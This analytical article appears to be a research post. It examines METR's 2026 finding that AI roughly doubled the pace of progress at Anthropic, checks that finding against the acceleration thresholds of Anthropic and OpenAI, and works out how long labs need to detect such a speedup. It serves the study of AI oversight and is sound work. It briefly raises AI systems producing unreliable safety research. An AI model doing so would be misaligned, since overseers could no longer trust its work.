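| Comparison | Since October 2025 against before | October 2026 against March 2024 to October 2025 |
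| Central estimate | 1.9 | About 2 |
| Range | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) | Roughly 1.3 to 3 |
| Basis | A fit to benchmark scores | The view of most METR staff on the project |

The slope ratio describes one index, while the overall judgement also draws on interviews, surveys and the redacted data. The judgement's wider range reflects doubts that a fit to scores leaves out, such as whether the index measures the right things. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or to 3, but it did not present these as the ends of a formal interval.

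The ratio of 1.9 is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic published in April for a break at Claude Opus 4.5, but the evidence for it is much better. In April, one model was about 6 points above the old trend after a few months. If the AECI used to rise by about 14 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 over a full year puts the newest models more than 12 points above the old trend. An error of 3 points in the latest score would change the ratio by only about 0.2. A single large training run could explain the April gap, but it is a poor explanation for a gap that has roughly doubled since.

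The interval is still too wide to tell whether the ratio is above or below 2. It may need to be slightly wider if METR chose October 2025 as the break because the scores appeared to bend there.

METR had reasons to expect a lower figure. In its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR explained that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in compute. Other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to make up for this. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. The finding is somewhat more credible because it went against METR's expectations, although some of the team still disagree about it.

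### Ruling out faster growth in compute

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic is using more compute than a year ago, but compute was already growing before October 2025, and the old trend includes the effect of that growth. More compute would steepen the trend only if compute grew faster than it used to.

An acceleration of 1.9x adds about 12.6 points a year to the AECI's old trend of 14. If the AECI rises 7 points for each tripling of effective compute, the relationship Cunningham and colleagues used for Epoch's index, compute would have to grow by about seven times its usual annual factor to supply all of those extra points, for example 22x instead of 3x. METR had figures for training compute in many areas, and a jump of that size would be hard to miss. Its finding on compute is therefore probably its most secure, even though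 Anthropic redacted the numbers.

The finding covers training compute only. METR lists compute for experiments separately when it discusses bottlenecks, and a lab that greatly increased that compute could find better algorithms without any extra help from AI. According to METR posts quoted by ETV Bharat, its full analysis divided the acceleration between compute, data and algorithmic progress, but the public cannot see how it treated experiments.

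### How METR reached 80%

METR concluded that AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Its best guess is about 80%. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports this estimate.

The figure refers to the acceleration, which is only part of total progress. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for about 40% of current progress. The rest is progress at the old pace, plus a small increase from other causes.

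METR seems to have reached its estimate partly by elimination. Once it ruled out training compute, the main alternatives were hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. Rodriguez reports that these may have started the speedup but could not explain why it lasted. The 2024 speedup also lasted, apparently because of a new training method. However, METR could look for such a method in Anthropic's records, which outsiders studying the 2024 speedup could not do.

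METR also thinks AI's share grew over the year and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% therefore describes October 2026, and the average since October 2025 must be lower. If AI's share averaged half, a slope ratio of 1.9 would be 1 for the old pace, plus 0.45 from AI and 0.45 from other causes.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains are not the same as acceleration of the whole company, according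 to Infobae.

Even an accurate 12x figure would not determine the pace of progress. If labour and compute have equal weight in research and algorithms account for half of progress, 12x gives an acceleration factor of 2.2. If compute instead has two thirds of the weight, the factor is 1.6. With equal weights but an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute, it is 1.4. METR wrote that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they are also consistent with a much smaller effect.

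The same calculation, run backwards from METR's finding, gives the implied labour uplift. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has added 0.8 to a baseline rate of 1. This requires a labour uplift of nearly 7 under the equal-weights assumptions, or about 4.2 with Greenblatt's weights, which give algorithms and labour more influence.

Both are well above Thomas Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026. His estimate could still be right if AI's contribution grew a lot between then and October, as the staff's answers suggest. Otherwise, either METR's attribution is too high or research depends less on compute than these assumptions imply. The redacted data on algorithmic efficiency might show which explanation is right, but the public evidence does not.

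### Bottlenecks over the next year

METR looked for limits that might stop capabilities from improving further within 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data. It wrote that it was not confident in this result because its understanding of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

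NDTV reported this as a finding that there were no bottlenecks, which is a stronger claim than METR made. METR could have missed one, and the analysis others would need to look for it is redacted.

METR's four limits do not include people's time, but Anthropic has already described human code review as a bottleneck. Most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could soon change. If it doesn't, researchers' time could become the limit.

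### Errors in both directions

METR said its estimate could be too low because some growth rates appear to have risen further recently, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress again, or because AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR said the estimate could also be too high if it gave too little weight to other causes of Anthropic's progress, to the index's focus on tasks that are easy to verify, or to the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

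If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than the baseline METR measured, a slope ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. There is some evidence that the baseline was slow, since Anthropic spent part of the past year catching up with its rivals on Epoch's index and may have been recovering from a weak period.

The focus on verifiable tasks matters more for Anthropic's threshold, which is about AI capabilities overall. The tasks METR calls well specified are ones that software or a language model can grade. METR said it was more uncertain about what the acceleration means for broader, messier work. If well-specified tasks made up half of overall capability and the other half kept improving at its old rate, doubling the rate of progress on well-specified tasks would raise overall progress to only 1.5 times its old rate. The one-half weight is an illustration, since there is no agreed way to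 weight the two kinds of task.

### Applying the July 2026 test

In a post quoted by Zvi, Ajeya Cotra compared METR's report with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. METR's central estimates seem to support that reading. Progress is about twice as fast as before, AI is probably the main cause, and there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. But the policy's conditions are more specific, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

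Substitution, the other way to meet the threshold, is the easiest to assess. It requires models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not seem close to this. METR's account of AI as mainly an assistant is consistent with that assessment.

The acceleration test starts with an observed or expected doubling in overall capabilities. On well-specified tasks, METR's central estimate of the speedup is about 2, so the true figure is roughly as likely to be above 2 as below it. An observed doubling is less likely for capabilities overall, since progress on messier tasks has probably sped up less.

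Progress must also be double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. METR's slope ratio compares the present with the past, so it does not measure this, but combining it with the 80% attribution gives a rough estimate. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now be 1.2 times as fast as before. Actual progress would then be about 1.67 times as fast as progress without AI, which is less than the required doubling.

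| Acceleration against the past rate | Pace without AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | Acceleration against the pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 1.36 | 2.1 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

On these figures, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to be twice as fast as it would be without AI. The 2.7 figure is within METR's range but well above its central estimate.

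The table assumes that AI contributed nothing during the baseline period, which is unlikely. If AI was already speeding up progress by 20% between March 2024 and October 2025, the pace without any AI would now be about 1.03 times the old pace. Progress at twice the old pace would then be 1.9 times as fast as progress without AI. The result therefore depends on how much AI was helping two years ago, which nobody measured.

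The policy also requires progress to be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. METR used an average for the whole baseline period, and the fastest stretch within it may have been quicker. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best models gained 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, but about 17 a year over the three releases from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the AECI followed the same pattern, METR's ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 when measured against that faster stretch. If a generation means a main version number, the baseline would be the 13 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude Opus 4, and the ratio would be just over 2. Anthropic has not defined a generation, and the definition could determine whether the threshold has been crossed.

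METR's findings clearly satisfy the condition on causes, which requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable in substantial part to automated research or engineering. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August and doing large parts of most of the rest, which weakens the objection that this was assistance rather than automation.

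The threshold also requires that even greater acceleration seem likely if the trend continues, which is harder to judge. METR saw a "significant risk" of faster acceleration, which is weaker than calling it likely. McCandlish summarized METR's view as being that the pace could speed up further by default.

Even taken literally, the staff's estimates do not show a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a loop would need research effort to grow by about 15% for every point on Epoch's index. The self-reported gain rose from about 6x to 12x between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If that took four months and the index rose by about 9 points over the same period, the gain grew by about 8% per point. But Anthropic's condition can be met without such a loop, and AI's share of the work is rising quickly, so some further acceleration seems more likely than not.

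Progress observed by October 2026 probably fell just short of Anthropic's threshold as written, mainly because the threshold compares progress with a world without AI. This is a close call that rests on METR's judgement about evidence nobody else can check. Cotra's reading is right if progress should instead be compared with Anthropic's own recent past.

### A threshold met by expectation

Expected progress makes the case considerably stronger. If AI's share of the acceleration rose from 80% to 90%, progress would need to be only 2.25 times as fast as before to be twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over the year and saw nothing that would stop that growth in the next year. A company that expects those trends to continue for another model or two can reasonably conclude that it will cross the threshold.

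Anthropic has not published the forecast behind its determination. Zinner points out that the prospectus does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them and when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not report them because of the redactions. Outsiders can at least partly check a claim about observed progress against the scores of public models, but they have almost nothing to check an unpublished forecast against.

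The determination appeared in a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page as of 12 November. A statement in a prospectus carries some weight because a company can be liable for misleading investors. But that liability also gives lawyers a reason to disclose every risk that might come true, so the determination may err on the side of caution.

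One day earlier, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But a system card is a poor place to assess a threshold on the pace of progress, since that pace depends on a series of models. Someone who read only the system cards would have thought Anthropic was still below the threshold.

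McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was still assessing the data and their implications, and that further reports would follow. Anthropic does not appear to have published the promised analysis by early December.

### Anthropic's delay and the evidence on its rivals

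On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), citing AFP, reports that the company has also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards.

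Anthropic now also waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier work on future models, except on safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account that quotes Amodei's essay. Amodei wants the US Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people, but may soon be able to.

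METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one of OpenAI or Google. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, a claim too vague to compare with a slope ratio. OpenAI has published more detailed records of its agents' work, but no acceleration factor. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Such evaluators could repeat METR's comparison at OpenAI if the company also showed them its unreleased models.

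## Whether acceleration can be detected in time

METR believes the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 may already have crossed the company's acceleration threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months later. If progress was running at double speed, more than seven months' worth of progress at the earlier rate happened in between. Some delay is unavoidable because measuring a rate takes time. How much the delay matters depends on how long the measurement takes, whether other signs appear sooner, and how long safeguards take to put in place.

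### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose a hypothetical company's models have gained 15 points a year on a capability index for several years, and the company gets one new score a month. Noise scatters the scores around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. The pace then doubles to 30 points a year. After a month, the newest model is only 1.25 points above the old trend, well within the noise, so the company has to wait for more scores and fit a line through them. With n monthly scores since the change, the uncertainty in the line's slope, in points a month, is

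standard error of the slope = scatter × √(12 / (n³ − n))

With three scores, the standard error of the slope is 17 points a year, which is more than the 15-point increase the company is looking for. With five scores it falls to 7.6, which puts the new slope about two standard errors above the old one, a common standard for ruling out chance. With six it is 5.7. The doubling therefore takes five to six months to detect, and by then the models have made as much progress as they would have made in 10 to 12 months at the old rate.

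Even this is a little optimistic, because luck affects the new scores too. With five new scores, the company has only an even chance of passing the test. It needs seven for a 90% chance.

A larger acceleration is easier to see, but more progress happens while the company waits. The two effects nearly cancel:

| New pace | Monthly scores needed | Baseline progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 8 | 12 months |
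| 2x | 6 | 12 months |
| 3x | 4 | 12 months |
| 5x | 3 | 15 months |

With this much noise, then, good evidence of an acceleration costs about a year of baseline progress, almost regardless of its size.

A gradual acceleration takes longer to detect. If the pace rises steadily from 15 to 30 points a year over 12 months, the fitted slope passes the test after nine months. The company would then estimate that progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before, when it would already be 1.75 times as fast. The slope averages over the recent past, so it understates the current pace while progress is speeding up.

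The company can shorten the wait if it knows when the change began, perhaps because it gave its researchers a much better model on a particular day. It can then make the new line start from the old trend on that date, and three monthly scores are enough. Infrequent releases lengthen the wait:

| Time between scores | Wait if the break date is unknown | Wait if it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 3 months |
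| 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |

If AI progress doubles in speed, a company makes two months of baseline progress for each month it waits for evidence. A company that has only two scores a year and doesn't know when the speedup began would make two years of progress before it could be confident that anything had changed.

Fixing the start of the line also makes a one-time jump in scores more likely to cause a false alarm. If a single large training run raised all later scores by 4 points and growth then continued at its old rate, a line with a fixed start would probably pass the test for acceleration after three scores. A line fitted only to the new scores would usually show no change.

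### Delays in practice

Analysts took much longer than this to establish the speedup of 2024. The best estimate is that progress on Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024, but Epoch did not report strong evidence of an acceleration until 16 April 2026. At 1.85 times the earlier pace, those two years produced as much progress as about 3.7 years would have before. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the index did not exist in 2024 and Epoch was not monitoring for accelerations.

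According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that the time horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported the faster rate. With so little data, it was reasonable for METR to keep its main estimate of the doubling time at seven months until January 2026. The original report dates from March 2025, so the time horizon could have doubled two or three more times at the faster rate before METR changed its estimate.

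### OpenAI's fivefold indicator

OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical self-improvement requires a generation of models to arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace sustainable for several months. If "several" means four, OpenAI would make as much progress before the indicator was met as it would in 20 months at the 2024 rate.

A critique published in May 2026 argued that this is far too late. It took "several" to mean six months and estimated that roughly three years of progress would happen before the trigger. That estimate is slightly high, because six months at five times the usual rate is two and a half years of progress. But the critique also assumed that the pace would jump straight from 1x to 5x, which leaves out any progress made during the climb. If the pace instead rose to 5x at a constant percentage rate over a year, that year would contain two and a half years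 of progress, and the six months at 5x would bring the total to five years. On the same path, the pace would pass Anthropic's twofold level after about five months, when less than eight months of progress had happened.

However, the wording lets OpenAI act earlier if it decides after one four-week generation that the pace is sustainable. It would then be acting after the equivalent of 20 weeks of progress at the 2024 rate. The indicator does not require OpenAI to decide that early.

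The critique's other objection is that nobody can measure the indicator. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to judge whether two improvements are equal, or specified how many months count as several. A company under commercial pressure could use these gaps to avoid finding that the threshold has been reached.

A fivefold acceleration would exceed the existing measurement error, although the critique suggested it might not. The 95% interval for the halving time of compute requirements runs from about 4.5 to 14.3 months. Its ends differ by a factor of about three, so a fivefold change from any point in the interval would fall outside it. In the worked case, a fivefold acceleration shows up in three monthly scores. A better argument in the critique is that recent gains come largely from post-training, which researchers measure less precisely.

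A lagging test has some advantages. OpenAI's policy requires it to halt development at Critical, and a company will want strong evidence before doing that. An observed acceleration is also harder to dismiss than a prediction, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about whether compute or human judgement will limit progress. Reliably measuring a fivefold speedup would take about three months anyway, so waiting for "several months" adds less delay than it appears to.

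The main problem is that OpenAI has little earlier warning. Its leading indicator is a superhuman research scientist, and the framework provides no benchmark or method for recognising one. By the time AI systems do research better than the best people, the acceleration may be well under way. The critique also noted that outside evaluators had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It called for independent bodies to decide when the threshold is met.

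### Thresholds based on what AI can do

The critique proposed instead that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher without AI needs to write a paper for a leading conference. It estimated that this left about two years to prepare, with the horizon doubling every three and a half months.

The true figure is probably closer to 15 months than two years. METR counts working time, so two months of work is about 350 hours, which is about four and a half doublings from the 16 hours METR gave as a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview. The two-year estimate would be about right if all 24 hours of each day counted as working time.

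This threshold would be easy to state in advance, and measurement errors would be tolerable. The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler found plausible would make all of METR's horizons 2.3 times too long, in which case the measured horizon would cross the threshold only about four months early. But measuring a two-month horizon would depend on METR's newest tasks, and the lengths of many of those tasks are estimates.

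A horizon threshold is also set on capability rather than the speed of progress, so AI systems would eventually meet it even if progress never accelerated. It is therefore a poor test of whether acceleration has happened, but a reasonable early warning that it might.

CSET suggests tracking AI systems' progress up a ladder of research work, from software engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally setting strategy. Full automation requires reaching the top of the ladder, so there may be little direct evidence of it until shortly before it arrives. How quickly AI systems climb the lower rungs could give some earlier warning. In January 2026, CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs.

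These tests can raise false alarms because AI systems may master the tasks that are easiest to test and then stall. They can also miss an acceleration. If people using AI assistants are enough to double the pace, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, that could happen while AI still fails at research strategy.

### Forecasting the next model

A company can score its own models before it releases them. According to dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training a month or two apart, so scoring each one would give data at close to the monthly interval used in the worked case.

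Forecasts can give even earlier warning. A developer can train small models with a new method and extrapolate from their results to the large model it plans to build. A reliable forecast six months ahead would eliminate the detection lag in the worked example.

Forecasts of model performance would have to be quite accurate to help detect acceleration in time. Six months after a doubling from 15 to 30 points a year, a model should be 7.5 points above the old trend. If forecasts for that date typically miss by 4 points, a predicted surplus of 7.5 is less than two standard errors. Forecasts can also be wrong in the same direction several times in a row, for example if gains in small models repeatedly shrink at full scale. Outsiders could judge the accuracy of companies' forecasts if companies recorded them with an auditor and later published the results.

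METR published its own estimate five days before Anthropic declared its threshold met based on expected progress, so the forecast gave no extra warning. The policy doesn't state how likely a doubling must be before Anthropic "expects" it. A company that needs to be 90% sure will get little extra warning from this condition, and one that acts at 30% will have many false alarms.

Earlier thresholds with lighter consequences could also help. For example, a company could start central logging at an estimated 1.3x and begin its most demanding security work at 1.5x. These levels are harder to distinguish from normal progress, so they suit safeguards that are worth having even if the estimate is wrong.

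### Signs inside a company

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research and its oversight. Seven of them are relevant to early detection. They appear here roughly in the order in which they might change:

| Metric | Possible first sign | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | New models can do work that earlier ones could not | The tests leaked into training data, or real work is messier |
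| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Managers let AI launch training runs or change production code | Written permissions differ from practice |
| Researchers' time | People move from writing code to directing and checking AI | The company changed its priorities |
| Use of computing power | Internal AI agents take a larger share | Customer demand fell |
| Capital share of research spending | Spending shifts from staff to compute | The company bought chips for larger training runs |
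| Compute efficiency | The compute needed for a given score falls faster than before | The gain came from scale and not from better research |
| Number of researchers | The company hires fewer engineers | Funding or the labour market changed |

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how researchers spend their time with software that classifies what is on their screens. This could reveal a shift away from coding within weeks of a new tool's arrival, long before a better model appeared. But the shift would not show that research had become faster. In METR's 2025 trial, developers spent less of their time coding when they used AI, but AI slowed them down.

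The capital share is easier to calculate from existing accounts but harder to interpret. Suppose a lab spends $300 million a year on staff and $700 million on compute, a capital share of 70%. If it spends another $200 million on AI agents for its researchers, the share rises to 75%. The share would rise by the same amount if the lab spent the money on a larger training run instead. Chan and colleagues recommend combining this metric with a breakdown of how the lab uses its compute, which would distinguish the two cases.

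The number of researchers is probably the slowest sign of acceleration. AI can make each researcher more valuable until it can replace them, so a company might keep hiring up to the point of full automation. CSET adds that companies could sideline staff before changing how they hire or fire.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag, and that by the time these metrics look worrying, the opportunity to intervene may have narrowed considerably. The metrics may also barely change when it matters most. By Amdahl's law, the labour uplift is a factor of 20 if AI does 95% of the work instantly, and a factor of 100 if it does 99%. A survey could easily miss that change of four percentage points, even though it would multiply the uplift by five.

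Revenue is a possible sign of acceleration that outsiders can see, since customers should pay more for better models. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about 10x a year and OpenAI 3x to 4x. If one company grows 3.5x every year and another, starting with a tenth of total revenue, grows 10x, their combined revenue grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

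### How well people foresaw 2026

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general (METR, 2025). The participants forecast whether effective compute would grow as much in any two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That is an acceleration factor of 3, or a year of past progress every four months. Starting from Anthropic's old estimate of 35x a year, a threefold acceleration would mean growth of nearly 43,000x a year.

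The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that faster growth in physical compute was unlikely and that post-training was the most likely source of acceleration. METR later found that faster growth in training compute did not drive Anthropic's speedup, which is consistent with the groups' view on compute.

The survey also tested which evidence would change respondents' forecasts. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median forecasts would be 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. METR took this as partial support for the idea that longer time horizons predict automated research, but the support comes from the superforecasters, since the experts' median hardly changed. Neither group thought that beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems,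 would be very informative, since many already expected it by 2027.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences of acceleration. The survey asked about four extreme outcomes, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Asking them to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. So people might still disagree about how strongly to respond even if acceleration were measured perfectly.

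Nobody can score the main forecast yet. METR's central estimate for 2026 was a factor of about 2, but it covers only Anthropic and only well-specified tasks. If the pace stayed at 2 for the first year of a two-year window, it would have to average 4 in the second year to meet the survey's definition. The medians are only rough guides because they come from 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude and may have understood the question differently.

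Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15x to 1.3x for this year is easier to compare with what happened. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though the low end of METR's range matches the top of his. If he meant only the speedup caused by AI, the comparable METR figure is lower, because METR attributes 80% of the speedup to AI. That implies about 1.8x the old pace, or 1.24x at the low end. His forecast was probably too low, and the main source of doubt is the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

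Rodriguez says some experts had also thought such a speedup was further off and changed their minds after reading METR's report. Zvi did not expect them to be surprised, since people inside the companies had been giving similar warnings for some time. He notes that a doubling in October 2026 is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI research speeds up quickly.

Forecasting benchmark scores accurately does not show that someone will be right about acceleration. When Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with the results, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups can predict next year's scores equally well and still disagree about whether AI systems with those scores will lead to automated research.

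CSET reached a similar conclusion from a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It found that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance because people can explain away evidence against their expectations. Those who expect fast progress can blame AI's failure at a task on poor software tools that developers will soon fix, while those who expect slow progress can say that the tasks AI has automated were the easy ones.

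METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, but as CSET points out, a bottleneck that nobody has observed may not exist or may not have begun to matter yet. A doubling of the pace of progress in 2026 is compatible with runaway acceleration, with a spurt that soon fades, and with fast progress in which people keep finding new work that AI can't do. It might not be possible to tell which of these is happening until the pace changes again.

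### False alarms and late responses

How much evidence a company should wait for depends on what it will do with it. In the simplest case, it should act when

probability of acceleration > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of acting late)

The company should act at a probability of 10% if acting late would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, and at 50% if the two would be equally bad.

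Suppose the company in the worked case thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress doubled on the day its researchers got a new model, and otherwise expects the old trend to continue. If its monthly scores exactly match what a doubling would predict, the probability rises to 23% after one score, 40% after two, 79% after three and 99% after four. The company could justify keeping better logs from the first day, starting expensive security work after two months, and halting development only after four. Under a policy with a single threshold and a single response, it would have to take all three steps on the same date.

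Some responses have so little downside that they need almost no evidence of acceleration. CSET recommends "low-regret" preparation, such as building society's resilience to cyberattacks and planning for a rapid jump in capabilities. Both would be useful even if AI progress never sped up.

A mistaken halt does much more harm. It delays the benefits of the halted work and may let a rival with weaker safeguards take the lead. People may also take the next alarm less seriously. OpenAI's framework addresses the competitive problem by letting the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk had not meaningfully increased. The May critique describes this provision as an escape hatch, and it does mean that a timely alarm might not lead to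 a strong response.

A company can restart a paused training run, but acting late can do damage that it can't undo. The company can't take back a stolen model, and it can't easily re-check months of safety research if the AI systems that did the work turn out to have been unreliable.

Safeguards take time to build. Rodriguez says Anthropic plans to have its stronger protections against theft, and its monitoring of AI development, in place by the time it reaches the threshold. It therefore needs a warning at least as far ahead of the threshold as the work will take. If a company needs six months to confirm that progress has doubled in speed and nine more to improve its security, it will make 30 months of baseline progress after the doubling before the protection is ready. If it relies on a forecast and starts the security work three months before the doubling, it will make only 12.
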